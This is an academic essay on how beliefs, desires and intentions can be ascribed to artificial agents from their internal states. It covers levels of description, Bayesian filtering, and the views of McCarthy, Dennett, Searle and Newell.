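# Grounding an artificial agent's beliefs, desires and intentions in its internal state

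## Beliefs, states and levels of description

An artificial agent is a machine or program that receives inputs from its surroundings and acts on them. People tend to describe such agents as they describe one another, saying that a thermostat thinks the room is too cold or that a chess program wants to trade queens. An engineer can describe the same thermostat or program without these words, by listing its internal quantities and the rule by which they change. Since the 1970s, computer scientists and philosophers have tried to connect the two descriptions and to specify what must be true of a machine's internal state for it to believe, want or intend something.

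Philosophers first raised this problem about humans. In 1974, David Lewis asked how someone who knew everything about a man named Karl as a physical system could work out from those facts what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis was replying to Donald Davidson, who had allowed the interpreter only facts about behaviour. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) applies Lewis's problem to AI systems, which suit it well because their builders can read every number in them.

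### State variables and update functions

A state variable is a quantity inside an agent whose value can change over time, such as a register, a memory cell or the activation of one unit in a neural network. The values of all the state variables at a given moment make up the agent's internal state. An update function gives the next internal state from the current state and input. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, write it as u(x, s), where x is the state and s the sensor input, and add a readout function r(x) that gives the agent's action. For the thermostat, x consists of a temperature reading and a target. Each new input overwrites the reading, and the readout switches the heater on whenever the reading is below the target. For machines whose state changes at random, u gives a probability for each possible next state.

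This definition does not refer to meaning. Even a stone warming in the sun has an update function, with its temperature as the state and the sunlight as the input.

### Propositions and attitudes to them

What an agent believes is a proposition, which is roughly what a declarative sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. One can represent propositions formally as sentences of some fixed language or as sets of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. In the second case, the proposition that it is raining is the set of all worlds in which it rains.

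"2 + 2 = 4" and "7 is prime" are different sentences, and a database could contain one without the other. But both are true in every possible world, so on the possible-worlds view they are the same proposition. Sets of worlds make uncertainty easy to handle, because one can assign probabilities to them. In *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, List (2022) shows how to construct worlds from sentences. Each world is a maximal consistent set of sentences, which means that adding any other sentence of the language would produce a contradiction. A sentence is true at a world if it belongs to that set.

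To believe a proposition is to take it to be true, to desire it is to want it to be true, and to intend it is to be set on bringing it about. Philosophers call these states propositional attitudes, and they include credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. If an AI system represents that lenders often refuse loans to some demographic group, it matters whether the system believes this or has it as a goal, as Chalmers points out. He also distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at the moment and would lie in a neural network's activations, from dispositional ones, which would lie in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

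Philosophers disagree about what makes a state a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most philosophers of mind broadly accept representational accounts, on which an agent believes that it will rain if it contains a representation with that content and the representation plays the right part in its inferences and choices. On dispositional accounts, whether an agent has a belief depends on its pattern of actual and possible behaviour, whatever lies inside it. A familiar difficulty for these accounts is that a belief alone doesn't determine behaviour, since someone who expects rain takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry. A dispositionalist can answer that an internal representation counts as a belief only because of the behaviour it supports.

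Both points also apply to machines. An observer who sees only an agent's behaviour can often explain it equally well by attributing a different belief, as long as they also change the desire they attribute. If the observer sees only the contents of memory, they still need a reason to call a particular memory cell a belief rather than a goal or a number the agent doesn't use.

### Levels of description and supervenience

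A level of description is a choice of variables, and of laws relating them, for describing a system. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) give the example of a computer running the command c = a + b. At the program level, the new value of c depends on the values of a and b. The hardware level describes transistors and electrons, and the spin of a particular electron makes no difference to c. List represents a level as a partition, which divides all the possible states into classes so that two states in the same class are indistinguishable in the level's concepts. Coarse-graining maps each lower-level state to its class. Levels need not form a single sequence. For example, biology and geology may both lie above physics, with neither above the other.

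Facts at a higher level supervene on facts at a lower level if the higher-level facts cannot differ unless the lower-level facts differ too. Davidson brought the term into the philosophy of mind in 1970, when he suggested that no two events could be alike in all physical respects but differ in some mental one. The reverse need not hold, since many lower-level states can go with a single higher-level one. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (Butterfield, 2012) gives the example of being locked, a property that a padlock with a key and a combination lock have by different means. In the same way, the belief that the room is cold might be a stored sentence in one machine, a number in a register in another, and a pattern over thousands of activations in a third. These states count as the same belief because similar inputs cause them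 and they have similar effects on what the machine does.

Supervenience is a weak relation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) stresses, a supervenience claim states that two sets of facts vary together, but not why. Any property supervenes on its own negation, since two things cannot differ in being red without differing in being not red, yet neither property explains the other. Saying that a robot's beliefs supervene on its memory therefore does not specify which memory contents go with which belief.

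It also matters whether the lower level includes only the agent's internal state or its environment too. In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. A person on Earth and her duplicate on Twin Earth have brains in the same state, yet her thoughts are about water and the duplicate's are about the other liquid. Externalists conclude that the content of a belief depends on both internal state and environment. Internalists hold that internal state is enough, and dispute the example.

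Anyone who defines belief for machines has to decide how much the definition should depend on the world outside the machine. For example, two identical thermostats both read 15 degrees, one in a kitchen and the other in a cellar. One can say that they share the belief "it is 15 degrees here", or that one has a belief about the kitchen and the other a belief about the cellar. On either account, whether a thermostat's belief is true depends on the room it is in.

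### Updating and translating

Beliefs change as inputs arrive, so it is not enough to match states with beliefs one moment at a time. Let c(x) be the higher-level description of the lower-level state x. Attempts to link levels return again and again to one requirement, that there be a higher-level update rule U with

c(u(x, s)) = U(c(x), s) for every state x and every input s.

On the left, the lower-level state updates and the result is then translated to the higher level. On the right, the state is translated first and then updates at the higher level. Both must give the same result, in which case Butterfield says that the dynamics of the two levels "mesh". As *Object oriented models vs. data analysis* (2015) puts it, the upper-level process then looks autonomous, because once started it needs no further details from the lower level. Meshing is not guaranteed, and *Generalized Emergence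 through Coarse-Graining* (2026) treats it as an additional condition, beyond the choices of how to coarse-grain states and their dynamics.

U exists if, whenever two lower-level states have the same higher-level description and receive the same input, the resulting states also share a description. U returns that shared description. If the resulting states ever have different descriptions, U cannot exist, because it would have to give two different outputs for the same description and input.

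*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) describes a counting machine that we can use to try out the test. Its only state variable is an integer, here called d, which is the number of heads minus the number of tails in the coin tosses so far. The parity of d passes the test. Each toss changes d by 1 and so switches its parity, which means we can update the parity without knowing d.

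A summary that looks more like a belief does worse. In this summary, the machine leans heads when d is positive, leans tails when d is negative, and is undecided when d is 0.

| d | Summary | d after one tail | Summary after one tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | leans heads | 1 | leans heads |
| 1 | leans heads | 0 | undecided |
| 0 | undecided | −1 | leans tails |
| −1 | leans tails | −2 | leans tails |

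After one tail, the state d = 1 becomes undecided, while the state d = 2 still leans heads. Both states began with the same summary and received the same input, so no rule can compute the next summary from only the current summary and the input. The summary still supervenes on d, because d determines it at every moment.

A probabilistic upper-level law would not work either, because the chance of moving from "leans heads" to "undecided" at the next toss is not fixed. Suppose the coin is fair and the machine starts at 0. If the machine leans heads after one toss, d must be 1, so the chance is 1/2. If it leans heads after two tosses, d must be 2, so the chance is 0. If it leans heads after three, d is 1 in three of the four equally likely cases and 3 in the other, so the chance is 3/8. In the vocabulary that Rosas and colleagues take from probability theory, the process is not strongly lumpable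 under this summary.

Butterfield notes that redefining the higher-level states can sometimes restore meshing, but here doing so removes all the simplification the summary provided. The summary would have to separate d = 1 from d = 2, then 2 from 3, since a tail takes these to 1 and 2, and so on without end. The coarsest description that both includes the three-way summary and has its own rule is d itself. And d is already a coarse-graining. A machine that stores separate counts of heads and tails passes through states such as (5, 3) and (12, 10), which both give d = 2. Virgo and colleagues show that updating the pair and then subtracting always gives the same result as subtracting and then updating.

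Whether a summary has a rule is separate from whether it is informative. Parity flips at every toss whatever the result, so it shows only whether the number of tosses was odd or even. Someone betting on the coin would want to know the three-way summary. If the machine itself bets on heads when d is positive, bets on tails when d is negative and passes when d is 0, its bet depends only on that summary.

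Butterfield endorses an argument by Christian List and Peter Menzies that a cause should be no more specific than its effect requires. The cape enrages the bull because it is red, not because it is crimson, since another shade of red would have had the same effect. By that standard, the machine bets on heads because d is positive, not because d is 7. The three-way summary is therefore the right level for explaining what the machine does now, but not for predicting its next state.

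### Bayesian filtering

The higher-level rule can come from a theory of how beliefs ought to change, rather than from the machine. The best-known such theory is Bayesian filtering, which applies when an agent cannot observe the state h of its environment, called the hidden state, but receives inputs that depend on it. The agent's belief b is a probability distribution over hidden states, as in *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025), and each new input s changes it in two steps.

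Predict: b⁻(h′) = Σₕ P(h′ | h) b(h)

Condition: b′(h′) = P(s | h′) b⁻(h′) / Σₖ P(s | k) b⁻(k)

Prediction projects the old belief forward using the agent's assumptions about how the environment changes. Conditioning then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each hidden state by the probability of the input given that state and rescaling the results so that they sum to 1. The recursion assumes that the next hidden state depends only on the present one. It also assumes, as *Two-Filter Adaptive Gaussian Mixture Smoothing for Nonlinear Systems* (2026) spells out, that each input depends only on the hidden state at that time.

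Suppose a robot is outside a door that is open with probability 0.5. At each time step, an open door stays open with probability 0.8, and a closed one opens with probability 0.4. The predicted probability that the door is open after one step is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. A sensor then reports "open", which it does 80 per cent of the time when the door is open and 20 per cent of the time when it is closed. Conditioning on this report raises the probability to 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08), or about 0.86.

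In a simpler version without probabilities, Virgo and colleagues say a belief can be the set of hidden states that remain possible. When an input arrives, the new set contains every state that some state in the old set could have led to while producing that input. If propositions are sets of worlds, a belief of this kind is a proposition.

An observer ties filtering to a machine by choosing an interpretation map ψ, which assigns a belief to each internal state. The translate-and-update requirement then becomes the consistency equation, ψ(u(x, s)) = F(ψ(x), s), where F stands for the two filtering steps. The counting machine has probabilistic interpretations that satisfy this equation.

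Three questions run through the attempts since 1976 to ground attitudes in internal states:

- How can propositions depend on patterns of internal state, when many patterns can realise one belief and the environment may help to fix what the belief is about?
- How do belief-update rules at different levels relate, and when does a machine's own update function, translated upward, match the rule that a logician or statistician would prescribe?
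- When does talk of an agent's beliefs track the mechanism that produces its behaviour, so that a change to the internal state behind a belief would change what the agent does in the way the belief would lead one to expect?

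## 1976 to 1979: Defining a machine's beliefs by its states

In 1976 John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", began drafting *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979), a paper on what it takes for a machine in a given state to believe a given sentence. He asked how to ascribe mental qualities to a physical system, even one whose workings we know completely, whereas philosophers had mostly asked how to reduce mental qualities to physical ones. He treated each quality separately because the machines of his day had "rather varied little minds" and a program could have beliefs without humour or a sense of beauty.

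### Legitimate ascriptions and useful ones

McCarthy defines ascribing a belief to a machine as legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The ascription is useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, explain or predict its behaviour, or repair it. A legitimate ascription can have little use. Ascribing beliefs is most straightforward for a machine of known structure, such as a thermostat, but hardly anyone needs to do it for such a machine. It is most useful for systems whose structure people know very incompletely.

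This view is hardest to defend for a program whose complete listing we have, because anyone with the listing could in principle simulate the program and predict everything it does without using the word "belief". McCarthy gave six reasons for using the word anyway. A listing doesn't show the program's state at a given moment, and what an observer can learn about that state may be easiest to express as a belief or a goal. A simulation might run a billion times too slowly, or need facts about the environment that nobody has. Some general statements about what the program does can't be established by any finite number of simulations, but its beliefs and goals may support them. Beliefs are also easier to understand than a listing. They are probably close to what the designer had in mind, so a programmer can diagnose a fault as a false belief and then look up how the program stores it. Finally,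 the difference between two programs may be easiest to state as a difference in what they believe.

His best practical example is a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer among many users. If it won't run a user's job, the user might guess that it believes he doesn't want his job run, has just had a turn, or has used up his quota. He can often test these guesses while knowing very little about the system's internals.

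All six reasons concern the limits of an observer's knowledge, and McCarthy conceded that mental terms are perhaps never logically required, even for people. He also saw a difference between the level of beliefs and the other levels in a computer. A programmer can ignore the transistors completely, because the values of the program's variables determine what it does next. Descriptions of people in mental terms, however, are always incomplete. Even when the lower level is deterministic, higher-level observations and laws don't fully predict behaviour, so the two levels don't mesh in the previous section's sense. Allen Newell's "knowledge level" of the early 1980s would also fail to predict behaviour fully.

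### Definition relative to an approximate theory

Some mental terms, McCarthy thought, have a meaning only inside a rough theory, and nobody can define them more precisely than the theory allows. Take a detailed theory T with state variable s, such as the full physical state of a machine and its surroundings. Take also a coarser theory T′ with state variable s′, such as a list of what the machine believes and wants. The predicate atp(s, T′) is true when T′ applies to a world in state s, and the relation corr(s, s′) holds when s′ corresponds to s. Two conditions link the theories:

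If atp(s, T′), then corr(s, s′) for some s′.

If corr(s, s′), then f(s) = f′(s′), for certain functions f and their counterparts f′.

For a thermostat, f could be whether a signal goes to the furnace. The sensor's physical state and the belief that the room is too cold must then give the same value for f.

The relation corr resembles a coarse-graining map but is weaker. T′ need not apply everywhere, so a thermostat at the bottom of a bath may have no s′. Neither condition involves change over time, so T′ can satisfy both without having its own update rule.

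T′ may also contain functions g′(s′) that correspond to no function of s. Someone might construct a matching g, but its definition would often look arbitrary, because people had only used g′ inside T′. McCarthy's examples all involve counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose a theory describes part of the world by three quantities x, y and z, which are all currently 1. A fourth quantity u equals f(x, y, z), where f(1, 1, 1) = 3 and f(2, 1, 1) = 5. The theory's states form a Cartesian product, so x can change while y and z stay the same. Within the theory, then, u is 3 but would be 5 if x were 2. The world may not have this structure. Someone could object that raising x to 2 would also raise y to 3, in which case u could take some other value.

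McCarthy gives the example of two ski instructors who disagree about why a student fell. One blames straight knees and the other badly placed weight. After watching a film, they agree that the student would have stayed up if he had bent his knees. They can settle the point without imagining a whole alternative world because they share a theory of skiing with separate components for knees and weight. McCarthy suggests that this might work better than David Lewis's treatment of counterfactuals, which appeals to the closest possible world in which the condition holds.

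Deliberate action is defined in the same way, as output that would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. An action is free if changing the belief "I should do X now" to "I shouldn't do X now" would have stopped it. In a theory whose states are lists of beliefs and goals, we can change one entry and see the result, but the physical theory has no single state in which only that entry differs. A thermostat that now registers cold would register warmth if the room were hotter, if someone held a candle under it, or if its sensor were faulty, and these are very different states of the world. This is why a concept like deliberate action can seem to disappear when we examine a machine in too much physical detail.

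A drawback of this method is that the same output can count as deliberate under one theory but not under another with different components. McCarthy separates "internal" questions, which have definite answers within a theory, from the "external" question of whether the theory as a whole is justified. His definition helps with internal questions, but to justify a theory as a whole he could point only to how well it fits a wide range of phenomena.

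### The belief predicate and the criteria for judging it

McCarthy wanted a structural definition of belief, based on the machine's state rather than its behaviour. A mental quality may have no effect on behaviour because another prevents it, as when politeness stops someone from saying that he thinks you are thick-headed. McCarthy also asked his readers to imagine a strict behaviourist trying to figure out a computer. Trying to define each quality by behaviour would fail, and the behaviourist would have to postulate a memory, an arithmetic unit and a control structure all at once, then test predictions from the whole.

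If we know a machine's structure, we can define a predicate B(s, p) that is true when the machine in state s believes the sentence p. The sentences come from a language that the observer chooses for convenience. The machine need not store or use them, so we can speak of the beliefs of dogs, corporations and operating systems. McCarthy called such a predicate a first-order structural definition.

This definition covers only one machine. A general first-order definition would be a single predicate B(W, M, s, p) that correctly said, for any machine M in any world W, whether M believes p when in state s. McCarthy didn't see how to write one and thought it impossible, though he had no proof. Multiple realisability illustrates the difficulty, since the same number in a register might be a temperature in one machine and a bank balance in another. McCarthy conjectured that many arguments against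 reducing the mind to physics would turn out to be sketches of arguments that mental concepts have no first-order definition. Donald Davidson had argued in 1973 that nobody could define the mental states of an artificial man physically, even with full knowledge of its construction. McCarthy accepted this for first-order definitions only.

His alternative was a second-order predicate β(W, M, B), which applies to belief predicates. It is true when B is a good account of what M believes in W. "Good" here means that B ascribes the beliefs we think M would have, whether or not those beliefs are true. McCarthy offered these criteria, where Bel(s) is the set of sentences that B ascribes in state s:

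- Bel(s) contains sufficiently obvious consequences of some of its members.
- Bel(s) changes reasonably and not too fast. New beliefs should follow from old ones, at least plausibly, or come in as observations or messages.
- Bel(s) is as consistent as possible.
- If some beliefs express goals, in the form "It would be good if ...", the machine does what it believes will achieve them.
- If the machine communicates, its assertions are among its beliefs, unless we ascribe to it a goal that involves lying.
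- Where the case calls for it, B ascribes introspective beliefs, such as the belief that it does not know how to fly to Boston.
- B is economical. If B₁ ascribes only some of the beliefs that B₂ does, and accounts for all the same outputs and changes of state, B₁ is better. A predicate that applies to a family of machines is better than one that applies to a single machine.

A stone has no beliefs by the last criterion, because ascribing none already accounts for everything it does. The criteria can conflict. Adding the obvious consequences of a belief makes an ascription less economical, and McCarthy did not say how to weigh one criterion against the other. He thought more work would sharpen the criteria somewhat, but that they should stay rather vague because belief covers a family of cases.

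These criteria judge whole belief structures. For single beliefs, McCarthy proposed that a machine in state s believes p if all "reasonably good" predicates B make B(s, p) true. This works well when the good predicates nearly agree. If no predicate is good, the machine trivially counts as believing every sentence, so the rule also needs at least one good predicate to exist. McCarthy said a second-order definition can't guarantee this. The beliefs that the good predicates share may also explain less than any one of the predicates does. Suppose one good predicate explains why a man took an umbrella by his belief that it will rain and his wish to stay dry, and another by his belief that the sun will be fierce and his wish for shade. The predicates share neither belief, and what they do share doesn't explain why he took the umbrella.

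### The thermostat

McCarthy chose the thermostat partly to provoke and partly because it is simple enough to show everything an ascription involves. It turns the heat on when the temperature is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the temperature is a degree above, and leaves it as it is in between. The simplest belief predicate uses three sentences, and he also gives the thermostat the goal that the room should be OK.

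| Temperature | Belief | Heat |
|---|---|---|
| a degree or more below the setting | "The room is too cold" | goes on |
| within a degree of the setting | "The room is OK" | stays as it is |
| a degree or more above the setting | "The room is too hot" | goes off |

The thermostat has no opinion about whether the heat is on, what the weather is like or who won the battle of Waterloo, and it doesn't believe that it believes anything. Ascribing beliefs to it meets the criteria that apply, because the beliefs are consistent, come from observation and lead to action that serves the goal. We don't need to add that the thermostat understands the concept "too cold", because the sentence we use to state the belief is in our language and not in the machine. Ascribing beliefs to a single thermostat has a modest benefit, but the same three beliefs fit thermostats that measure and represent temperature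 in quite different ways.

McCarthy also considered a second predicate, on which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He wasn't sure which predicate was better, though he preferred to include the temperature if we want to allow for errors in the thermometer. The translate-and-update test gives another reason for the richer predicate. If two thermostats both read 15 degrees, and one is set to 18 and the other to 22, both believe the room is too cold. When both then read 20, the first believes the room is too hot and the second still believes it is too cold. So the three-way belief has no update rule of its own unless the setting is fixed, but the pair of beliefs does.

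If someone cuts the wires to the furnace, the thermostat no longer affects the room. McCarthy would still say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because that description might well help a person trying to fix the heating. If the thermostat knows that the room is cold and the furnace is off, the fault lies somewhere between them. In a similar case, when it was too hot upstairs in his own house, McCarthy asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken; a controller had tried to turn off the hot water but couldn't because a valve had stuck.

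### The cryptogram argument

If two very different belief predicates could both be good, the rule that counts only shared beliefs might leave a machine with almost none. McCarthy expected this to be rare, by analogy with cryptograms. A codebreaker guesses a cipher system and stops when it turns the text into a plausible message. She never proves that her solution is the only one, but two different solutions are hardly ever found unless the text is very short. In the analogy, β corresponds to the general idea of a cipher and B to the particular system in use.

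The cipher analogy depends on how tightly B is restricted. A simple cipher has a short key, so a long text is unlikely to have a second solution. When the key is as long as the message, a codebreaker can extract any message of that length. A belief predicate that could pair each state with any set of sentences would be just as unconstrained. McCarthy restricted B by preferring predicates that are economical and cover a family of machines, but he didn't show that these preferences are enough to rule out competing interpretations.

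McCarthy also argued that if equally good but radically different ascriptions were common, we would notice unresolvable ambiguities in what we ascribe to our acquaintances. This is weak support, since people who interpret one another in the same way would agree even if another way worked just as well. He also described a case that would count against him. If someone builds a program that stores sentences and reasons with them, a good β should accept the predicate that ascribes those sentences, and he would be "somewhat embarrassed" if it accepted an entirely different set equally well. Uniqueness was therefore a conjecture, and later researchers proved that beliefs and goals inferred from behaviour need not be unique.

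### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had reached a similar view of machines by considering how people predict them. In *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) he described three ways to predict the moves of a chess computer. One can take the physical stance and use the laws of nature to trace the effects of each input through the circuits. One can take the design stance and assume that each part does its job and follows the program. The best chess computers were already too complicated to predict in either of these ways, so an opponent adopts the intentional stance. He treats the computer as rational, ascribes information and goals to it, and works out its best move.

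Each stance gives quicker but riskier predictions than the one before it. A prediction from the design stance fails if the machine breaks down, and one from the intentional stance also fails if the program is badly designed. Dennett called the choice of stance pragmatic. He thought it made no difference whether one called the computer's states beliefs or "Intentional whatnots", because the predictions would be the same. He also regarded the intentional stance as a loan, because it assumes rationality without explaining it. A theorist must still find mechanisms that perform the functions attributed to the messages and beliefs.

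*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) makes a stronger claim. A system believes p if p occurs as a belief in the most predictive interpretation of the system, and whether an interpretation predicts well is an objective matter. Robert Nozick had asked whether people would fail to count as believers from the point of view of Martians clever enough to predict human behaviour particle by particle. Dennett answered that such Martians would miss something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares, countless other finger movements and vibrations of the vocal cords would have had the same effect on the market. The Martians could predict the actual movements and still fail to see what all the alternatives have in common.

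McCarthy had imagined observers who, unlike Dennett's Martians, can't compute everything. They are robots built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off by a single rule depending on their eight neighbours. Even if the robots knew that rule and the exact starting state of their world, they couldn't predict one another by simulation, because a simulation inside the world runs more slowly than the world does. McCarthy claimed, without proof, that a successful robot would therefore have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the others. Dennett holds that the beliefs are there even when the observer can compute everything.

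### Real patterns

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) uses compression to test for the kind of pattern that someone could miss while predicting every detail. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than a bit-by-bit copy, whether or not anyone has found that description. In one example, a picture has ten rows of ninety dots, each row alternating between ten black and ten white, with noise that changes some of the dots. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A shorter message would give the rule and then list the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to identify any one dot, so twenty exceptions take 200 bits. With too much noise, the list of exceptions gets so long that this message is no longer shorter.

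Dennett applied this to the Game of Life, where one can build a general-purpose computer and program it to play chess. Predicting its next move cell by cell requires updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, but someone who sees it as a chess player can predict the move by working out White's best option. This prediction will sometimes fail, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine. Dennett treats such failures as noise.

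If some failures of prediction can count as noise, more than one pattern can fit the same person's behavior. Brown and Jones ascribe somewhat different beliefs and desires to the same woman, Ella. Each predicts well over the long run and treats occasional failures as noise, but they disagree in some important cases. Brown expects Ella to kill herself and Jones doesn't. Even if she does, Dennett argues, Brown's interpretation need not be better overall, since Jones may have been right on other occasions when Brown was wrong. There could be two such interpretations with no deeper fact to decide between them.

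This goes against McCarthy's expectation and Dennett's own earlier view. In 1981 Dennett had endorsed the cryptogram analogy and called radically different interpretations of human beings "practically negligible". The story of Ella shows that his definition permits such rivals, but not that any exist, because he stipulates that both interpreters keep succeeding. Under McCarthy's rule, if both predicates are good and only one of them ascribes the intention, Ella doesn't determinately have it.

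### Structure or behaviour

McCarthy said that he and Dennett had very similar reasons for ascribing mental qualities to machines, and that his paper added criteria for particular ascriptions. He wants B to explain changes of internal state as well as outputs, whereas Dennett holds that an internal feature is a representation solely because of its role in regulating the system's behaviour.

These views give different results for the coin-counting machines of the previous section. One machine stores the numbers of heads and tails and the other stores only the difference, but both bet the same way. After eight tosses, the first machine's memory contains 5 and 3. McCarthy's criteria favour ascribing to it a belief about how many tosses there have been, because that helps to explain how its state changes. By Dennett's standard, the two machines have the same beliefs, because ascribing the extra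 belief to the first does not improve predictions of its bets.

Dennett and McCarthy also disagreed about logic. A mouse that sees a cat on the left and believes "if there is a cat to the left, I had better not go left" must in some sense infer that it had better not go left. Dennett held that an observer predicting the mouse's behavior may treat this step either as a rule the mouse follows or as a further belief. McCarthy wanted to distinguish believing a law of logic from merely using it, since believing it requires a language with sentences about sentences. He also thought that Dennett credited chess programs with too much. Their beliefs nearly always concerned particular positions, and no program of the time could represent the thought that Black had a weak pawn that White might put pressure on.

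Dennett rejected the inference from a pattern in behaviour to a matching pattern in the brain, though he didn't deny that believers have internal structure. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains sentence-like structures corresponding to them. Dennett replied that many small processes, none of which corresponds to a belief, could together produce the pattern an interpreter sees. In 1981 he had thought some version of Fodor's hypothesis would probably prove correct, but he considered it an empirical claim about brains, not part of what "belief" means.

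### Do thermostats make belief too cheap?

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle objected that the study of the mind starts from certain facts, including that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that contradicts this is false. He argued that such a theory also can't explain what is special about minds, because if a thermostat has beliefs, telephones and livers may have them too.

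*Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (McCarthy, 1980) answers that not all machines have beliefs. Ascribing beliefs to a system is useful only where they satisfy the axioms and are the best way to express what someone knows about the system. A thermostat sometimes qualifies, as when an adult tells a child that a candle held underneath will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. McCarthy compared thermostats to 0 and 1, which belong in the number system even though nobody needs a number system to count zero or one things. *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (McCarthy, 1983) compares the thermostat to the number one and a stone to zero.

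This reply makes usefulness depend on the observer, since the child gains from the word "thinking" and a heating engineer doesn't. Legitimacy was not supposed to depend on the observer. But Searle would deny that "it thinks the room is too hot" expresses the same information about a thermostat as about a person, and the number analogy doesn't settle the question.

Dennett tried to limit what counts as a believer by asking what we gain by ascribing beliefs to it. One could predict that a lectern will stay put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett rejected this ascription because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs to fit. McCarthy's economy criterion also excludes the lectern, because its behaviour can be explained without beliefs, but neither test excludes the thermostat.

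Dennett explains why the thermostat's beliefs have so little content. The same device, connected to other equipment, could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its state is about room temperature only because of what it is attached to. In McCarthy's terms, the simple thermostat is a very short cryptogram, open to many interpretations. Dennett then imagines adding eyes that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other settings where the same internal organisation would work, until hardly any interpretation but one remains. Dennett concludes that there is "no magic moment" at which a device on this path begins to represent the world. Someone who shares Searle's starting point can accept every step and still ask which addition turned a control state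 into a belief, though on Dennett's account no single one did.

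## 1980 to 1992: Knowledge level, symbol level and belief update at each

In August 1980, Allen Newell gave the first presidential address of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, later published as *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1981). Computer engineers already described a single machine in several ways, and Newell proposed adding a description in terms of its knowledge and goals. He used "knowledge" to mean what philosophers would call belief, since he didn't require it to be certain or even true.

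### The hierarchy of levels

The device level is the lowest in the hierarchy, and there the machine consists of electrons and magnetic domains. The levels above it are, in order, the circuit level, with voltages and currents, the logic level, with bits, and the symbol level, where programs process symbolic expressions. Each level has a medium, components that process the medium, laws for assembling components into systems, and laws of behaviour. One can define a level without mentioning any other, which is why programmers don't need to understand electronics. One can also define it by building it from the level below, and the two definitions must agree.

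Newell placed the knowledge level immediately above the symbol level. The table compares both with the register-transfer level, which is the upper part of the logic level and groups bits into registers.

| | Register-transfer level | Symbol level | Knowledge level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | bit vectors | symbols and expressions | knowledge |
| Components | registers, functional units | memories, operations | goals, actions, a body |
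| Laws of assembly | transfer paths | designation, association | none |
| Law of behaviour | logical operations | sequential interpretation | the principle of rationality |

A system at the knowledge level is an agent with almost no structure. Its knowledge has no maximum size and no format, because formats belong to the symbol level. An observer can predict what the agent will do from only what it knows, what it wants and what its body can do.

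Newell defined knowledge as whatever one can ascribe to an agent so that the principle of rationality yields its behaviour. He argued that no stored structure could be the knowledge itself. A chess position is finite, but an observer can't limit in advance the facts about it that might affect a good player's move. These include whether the queen can take the pawn now, whether it could do so next move, and whether it could if the bishop moved. A program works out such facts as it needs them, so its knowledge of the position corresponds to its data structures together with the processes that use them. A program with the same list of piece positions but no rules for moving the queen would have much less knowledge.

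### The principle of rationality

The principle is that an agent selects an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals. "Selects" here means that the agent adds the action to a set of candidates. If several actions lead to the same goal, it adds them all. Newell added that an agent with two goals prefers actions that serve both.

Suppose a robot wants to deliver a parcel and to recharge its battery. The corridor and the lift both lead to the right office, and the lift and the courtyard both lead past a charger. The robot will take the lift. But if only the corridor leads to the office and only the courtyard leads past a charger, no action serves both goals, and the principle doesn't determine which way the robot goes.

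Economists and decision theorists have extended the principle with preferences between goals and rules for risk. Newell accepted these extensions but held that none would determine the action in every case. A theorist can always posit preferences complete enough to specify a choice in every situation, but Newell thought this gave up the original project, because the choices no longer follow from what the agent knows about how to reach its goals.

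His example was Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?* A king makes his daughter's lover choose between two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a woman he will then marry. The princess knows which is which and signals to him to open one of them. He opens it, but the story ends without revealing what was behind it. Even a complete account of her knowledge wouldn't tell us whether she sent him to his death or to her rival. Her goals conflicted, and a description of her knowledge and goals may not include how she resolved the conflict.

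Predictions also fail because agents have limited time and memory. Newell ascribed to an agent everything that follows from the logical sentences it stores. No human knows all the consequences of a set of axioms, and philosophers had rejected similar definitions for this reason. Newell replied that the knowledge level is an approximation, which predicts well whether someone can find her own bedroom but poorly whether she remembers a telephone number she has just looked up. He recognised that one could excuse any failed theory this way, but argued that AI already had a theory of the symbol level, which describes how agents search for answers and can therefore explain where the approximation fails.

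Newell called the knowledge level "radically" incomplete because it may not be able to describe whole ranges of behaviour. At the symbol level, a program and its data determine what happens next. People therefore tend to mix the two levels. For example, they assume that a friend knows the way to a restaurant but allow that she may have forgotten it.

### Real levels or an observer's choice

Newell argued that computer levels exist in the world and "are not just a point of view", because they don't apply to everything. One can ignore the colour of any object and consider only its mass, but one can't describe an arbitrary electronic circuit as a logic circuit, since most circuits don't behave like one. Engineers also can't invent a new level between two existing ones at will. A level becomes a technology only if they can routinely build systems to specifications written at that level, and physics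 limits when they can. He thought that Dennett's intentional stance picked out the same class of systems as the knowledge level but treated the levels as dependent on the observer.

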